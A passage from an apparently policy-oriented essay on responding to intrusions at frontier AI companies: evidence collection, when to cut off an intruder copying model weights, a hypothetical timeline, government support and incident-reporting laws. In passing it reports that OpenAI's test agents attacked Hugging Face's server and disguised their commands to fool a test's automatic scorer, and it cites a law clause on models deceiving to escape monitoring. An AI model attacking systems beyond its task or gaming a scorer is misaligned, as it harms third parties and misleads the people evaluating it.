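Responders should collect evidence before they make repairs. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory by the cyber agencies of five countries, warns that administrators who rush to fix a machine often destroy the contents of its memory. CISA tells agencies to copy both memory and disk, and to record every item of evidence they collect. The joint advisory also recommends keeping logs for at least a year. A year of logs would not have covered the average BRICKSTORM intrusion, so a frontier AI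 company should keep its most important logs for longer.

Responders should assume that the intruder reads the company's email and chat. They need phones, accounts and hardened computers that don't depend on the compromised network, and they should call the users of affected machines instead of emailing them. CISA also warns against submitting malware samples to public analysis services, because the intruder may notice.

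CISA advises responders evicting an intruder to find every way in before closing any, since intruders often have several and can return to machines that staff have already cleaned. Engineers then carry out one coordinated plan, keep watching, and return to the analysis if the intruder reappears. The order of steps can matter even for a single password. The master account that signs login tickets on Windows networks keeps its last two passwords, so the joint advisory instructs administrators to reset the password twice and let the first change spread before making the second.

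Nelson and colleagues say that a victim may have to replace the hardware of every compromised system if the intruder is highly sophisticated and investigators can't establish everything the intruder did. For a large training cluster, this could be very expensive. A firmware analyst who can show that most of the machines are clean would save the victim far more than the analyst's annual salary.

The NCSC and CISA also differ on the review after an incident. The NCSC's *Responding to a cyber incident*, a guide for chief executives, recommends examining how several factors combined, without assigning blame. CISA wants agencies to confirm that they have removed the root cause, and then checks their work. An agency can't close a case until CISA agrees that it has dealt with the intruder. No outsider had that power over OpenAI when it rebuilt its package server and resumed hacking tests in July.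 An outside reviewer might have asked why the agents had attacked the server.

### Watch the intruder or cut the connection?

The joint advisory lists two instinctive reactions, blocking the intruder's servers and resetting passwords, among the common mistakes. A competent intruder has other servers and passwords. Doing either too soon reveals that the victim has noticed the intrusion, and the defenders lose track of the intruder, who may also hide its tracks or do more damage in response.

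CISA is more ambivalent. It wants agencies to understand the intrusion as fully as possible before containing it, but tells them to consider the risk of leaving the intruder in place in the meantime. Nelson and colleagues warn that deliberately delaying containment can be dangerous, because the intruder may gain more access or reach other systems, and they advise consulting lawyers first.

A rough calculation shows why possible weight theft favours cutting access. Let p be the chance that an intruder is copying the weights, V the loss if the copy is completed, s the chance that waiting would turn an unfinished theft into a finished one, and C the cost of acting early, including the pause and a harder investigation. Cutting access is the better choice when

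p × s × V > C

Suppose the loss V is $1 billion and the cost C of cutting the connection is $10 million. If waiting would certainly let the copy finish, the responder should cut the connection whenever the chance of theft is above 1%. Both amounts are invented, but the loss is so much larger than the cost that the threshold would stay low even if either amount were considerably wrong.

How long a company can safely watch an intruder before cutting off access depends on the speed of the connection. At 1 gigabit per second, an intruder can copy out a one-terabyte model in 2.2 hours, so waiting until morning is reckless. At 1 megabit per second, an hour of watching gives the intruder another 0.45 gigabytes, or 0.045% of the model. A company with a tight limit on outbound data can therefore watch for a while to learn how the intruder got in.

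The advisory's objection to blocking is also weaker here, because an intruder can easily get round a block on one address but not a block on all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights. Responders can cut that traffic and leave the intruder's other access alone for a few hours while they study it. The intruder will probably notice that the transfer has stopped and might then delete or alter files, so the company needs backups and signed hashes that the intruder can't reach.

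### An unexplained read of the weights

A hypothetical company has a one-trillion-parameter model that fills 1 terabyte. At 02:00 on a Saturday, an automated account that prepares new versions of the model for customers starts an unscheduled copy of the whole weight file to a research server. The research environment can send out 1 gigabit per second in total.

| Time | Who decides | What they do | Who is told |
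|---|---|---|---|
| 02:15 | Nobody yet | An automated rule raises an alert, two minutes after the internal copy finishes | On-call responder |
| 02:15–02:30 | On-call responder | Checks the job schedule and rings the engineer responsible for the account, who doesn't answer | A second responder |
| 02:30 | On-call responder | Blocks all outgoing traffic from the research environment, isolates the server without switching it off, and suspends the account | Heads of security and research |
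| 02:30–04:00 | Incident lead | Copies the server's memory, then its disk; saves login, storage, job and network records; stops the automatic deletion of old logs | Cloud provider and outside forensics firm |
| 04:00–08:00 | Incident lead | Adds up the outgoing traffic and searches for other copies and other uses of the account | Chief executive and lawyers; the FBI and CISA if there is still no innocent explanation |
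| 08:00–24:00 | Heads of security and research | Search for other footholds, check the hashes of the remaining weights and plan the eviction | The board, and any regulator whose deadline has started |
| Day 2 onwards | Both heads must approve a restart | Remove all the footholds together, replace keys and reopen connections in stages | Affected customers and partners |

The person on duty has to make the decision at 02:30. By then at most 225 gigabytes could have left, less than a quarter of the file, but by 04:13 the whole file could have gone. The chief executive should decide only on steps that affect the whole business, such as taking the customer service offline, and this case doesn't yet justify that. The NCSC says outside experts should advise the company and leave the main decisions to it.

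The phone call is a sensible check because CISA wants responders to rule out authorised work. The call could also warn a guilty employee, so the responder should go ahead with the cut after 15 minutes whether or not anyone answers.

Suppose the engineer rings back at 05:10 and says that she moved a backup job to the weekend. Google's investigator took Linwei Ding's word, and the incident lead shouldn't do the same with hers. The lead should check who approved the change, read the job's code and confirm that the file went only where the code sent it. If everything matches, traffic resumes at 06:00. For a training run that costs $1 million a day, the three-and-a-half-hour interruption costs about $146,000 at most. The company can tolerate that once or twice a year for a false alarm, but not every week, so it should also require people to register such jobs in advance.

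If nobody can explain why the weights were read, investigators have to find out whether they left the network. Network records are the best evidence, provided they cover every route out and come from equipment the intruder didn't control. If they show that only 3 gigabytes left during the whole period, the model almost certainly wasn't taken, since that is about 2% of even the 144-gigabyte compressed copy. A terabyte sent to an unfamiliar address would be close to proof of theft.

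The cases in between are difficult to judge. Up to 225 gigabytes could have left before the connection was cut, enough for the entire compressed copy. But the intruder would first have had to compress a trillion parameters, so investigators should check the server's processor use between 02:00 and 02:30. Fragments of the file or a compression program in the server's memory would also point to theft.

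Some routes leave no trace in the company's own network records. An intruder with cloud credentials might share a stored disk with an outside account, and only the cloud provider's records would show the copy. Someone on site could use a portable drive, so the lead should also save badge records and camera footage. The strongest proof of theft would be a copy of the weights on a server the intruder rented, but the company would normally need law enforcement to obtain that server's disk. If the network records are missing or the intruder could have edited them, the company should conclude that it can't tell whether the weights were stolen, and plan as though they were.

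In the United States, the FBI leads the pursuit of the intruder, CISA helps the victim protect its systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. Federal agencies must notify CISA within an hour of confirming an incident. No such rule applies to private AI developers, but contacting the agencies early makes sense because they may recognise an address or program that the company does not.

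### Government programmes for AI incidents

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, is the closest the US government has come to a procedure for incidents at AI companies. It grew out of two exercises in 2024, one at a Microsoft office and one at the data company Scale AI, in which officials and AI companies talked through hypothetical attacks. The playbook lists what a company should tell CISA about an attack on an AI system and explains how CISA may share that information, but it doesn't provide anyone to examine a training cluster. Participation is voluntary.

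In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to work with industry to add AI to response teams' standards and equipment, including the portable kits that investigators take to a victim's site. It also called for revising CISA's federal playbooks, whose 2021 edition has no procedures for AI models. The plan would require agencies' security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers during incidents. It also directed the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where companies could exchange warnings about threats to AI.

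In December 2025, NIST released a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which covers protecting AI systems and using AI in attack and defence. It is a planning framework, so a company still has to write its own incident-response procedures. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a warning about distillation that was more immediately useful to security teams. In Britain, the NCSC announced plans in July 2026 for a national cyber-defence capability built on AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

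The United States has weakened some of its incident-response institutions. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which traced Microsoft's failures in the Storm-0558 case, brought together officials and private experts to investigate major incidents and publish their findings. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

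The board couldn't compel anyone to testify, and some of its private members worked for companies that competed with those under review. But its repeated questions led Microsoft to correct a misleading public explanation. A similar inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion could have asked OpenAI who knew what in May and June, a question that METR's agreement with the company did not allow.

CISA lost about a third of its staff during 2025. The law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats lapsed for six weeks that autumn, until Congress extended it temporarily. Even for federal agencies, CISA's playbook had already made help depend on available staff and the priority of the incident. An AI company should therefore not count on CISA's help and should pay for its own investigators.

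### What companies must report

Existing reporting laws are poorly suited to the theft of model weights. Legal 500 points out that American breach-notification laws generally apply when someone takes personal information, such as Social Security numbers, and a weight file contains no such records in the usual sense. Britain's 72-hour rule for reporting personal data breaches has the same gap. The theft of one customer database could therefore trigger more legal duties than the theft of a frontier model alone.

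California's law mentions weights but sets a high bar. State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Access to weights, or their alteration or theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The other three kinds of incident are:

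- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A shorter deadline of 24 hours applies if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this deadline would not apply if a terrorist group stole a model's weights and was preparing to use them, because the theft would not be a critical safety incident until someone was hurt.

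The break-in at Hugging Face, the best-documented security failure at an AI company, may fall outside California's reporting duty under these definitions. It caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could cover it. OpenAI's agents did disguise their commands, but they did so to fool a test's automatic scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether this showed the materially higher catastrophic risk that the clause requires.

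SB 53 has more effect before an incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that covers securing unreleased weights and responding to critical safety incidents, and they may not make materially false statements about complying with it. A company that broke its security promises could therefore face a penalty after a theft that it had no duty to report. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the value of a frontier model. It also notes that SB 53 protects whistleblowers and New York's law does not. That protection could matter a great deal for breaches like the one on OpenAI's internal forum, which became public only because people disclosed it.

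New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. Including reasonable belief gives the company less room to delay reporting by prolonging its investigation. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

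However, the amended text published by the New York State Senate copies California's requirement of death or bodily injury. An earlier version on the Senate's website covered theft of weights, unauthorised access to them and their accidental release, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That rule was better because it would have excluded trivial cases, such as an employee opening the wrong folder, but the state would still have learned of a serious theft in time to act.

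The European Union comes closest to requiring such a report. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but defines a serious incident by its harm to people, property, the environment, fundamental rights or critical infrastructure. Legal 500 therefore describes the Act as oriented towards safety harms. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply, covers much of what this definition leaves out. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, and the code expressly includes the theft of model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

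Two US federal rules apply to some AI companies. The 2022 law on critical infrastructure, known as CIRCIA, will require companies to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, once CISA's final regulation is in force. CISA missed its original deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026. The 2024 draft regulation covered larger companies in the information technology sector and counted a substantial loss of confidentiality as a reportable incident, which should include the theft of a flagship model. Companies listed on a US stock exchange must also tell investors about a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The Attorney General can delay that announcement to protect national security.

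| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does weight theft count without physical harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | No |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, for signatories |
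| CIRCIA | CISA | 72 hours, once the final regulation is in force | Probably, under the 2024 draft |
| US stock-market rules | Investors | 4 business days after the company decides the incident is material | Yes, if material |

A federal policy cited in CISA's playbook also requires technology suppliers, including AI companies that sell to the US government, to promptly report incidents to the agencies they serve and to CISA. Separate rules cover incidents on classified systems, such as the Los Alamos system that ran o3.

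In the hypothetical case, the company would have few fixed deadlines on Saturday morning. If it had signed the EU code and found by noon that the weights had probably been stolen, it would have until Thursday to send its first report to Brussels. California would require no report unless someone was hurt. Legal 500 recommends exercises based on incidents that meet none of the statutory triggers, and this case would suit one.

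A government can warn other developers, look for a stolen model and prepare for its misuse only if it learns of the theft. Companies still have a reasonable case for narrow reporting laws, because early reports are often wrong and spies would want a government database of unfixed weaknesses at AI companies. SB 53 meets part of this concern by exempting incident reports from California's public-records law, and both states allow a company to amend its first report. A confidential notice of a few lines, sent to one agency, would also reveal little that the thief did not already know.

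### How closely should the state be involved?

States can respond to a compromise in ways that companies cannot. According to its *Incident management* page, the NCSC may have unique information that helps a victim understand an attack, and it offers to handle the victim's dealings with the rest of government. In the United States, CISA can bring in the NSA or the military's Cyber Command to help a federal agency. Legal orders can also reach servers that belong to other people, as one did in the Storm-0558 case.

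Speed is another argument. Federal agencies keep a standing authorisation on file that lets CISA start hunting for intruders on their networks when an agency asks for help. Without one, an AI company's lawyers would have to negotiate access while the intruder was still inside. Government responders who worked at the company permanently would be faster still, because they would already know the clusters and could act on classified warnings without explaining them to uncleared staff.

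The main objection to resident responders is the access they would need. Nelson and colleagues warn that any outside provider with privileged access brings a risk of dishonest insiders, or of intruders who compromise the provider first. The same risks apply to government staff, and RAND's list of breached organisations includes several intelligence agencies. Officials might also be pressured to use their position for other purposes, such as learning about unreleased models or monitoring customers' queries. Foreign customers would have good reason to worry about this even if it never happened.

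Companies may also speak less freely to responders who work for a government that might sue them. California is already suing OpenAI over its test agents, and SB 53 lets the state's Attorney General pass incident reports to the federal government and the legislature. Separating responders from regulators would reduce this problem, but a company's lawyers might still advise it to say as little as possible.

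Resident teams that keep one person on duty at all times at each of five companies would need about 25 people with rare skills. CISA would struggle to spare them after its recent staff losses.

The British approach is a cheaper alternative to resident officials. The NCSC vets private response firms and puts victims in touch with them, so it doesn't need the staff to handle every case itself. A government could do the same with firms able to investigate AI clusters, and give some of their staff security clearances and regular threat briefings. The AI company would choose the firm, limit its access and pay for it. Combined with a standing authorisation that the company could activate by phone, this would provide most of the benefits of resident officials without stationing them next to the weights.

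Governments could also help with vetting, which companies can't do thoroughly themselves. A government could offer voluntary background checks for the few hundred people with access to the weights and tell the employer only whether each person passed. This would still give officials influence over who works at a private company, and some good researchers would fail because of their nationality or family ties. People who fail should therefore be able to appeal, and the company should be free to employ them in work that doesn't involve the weights.
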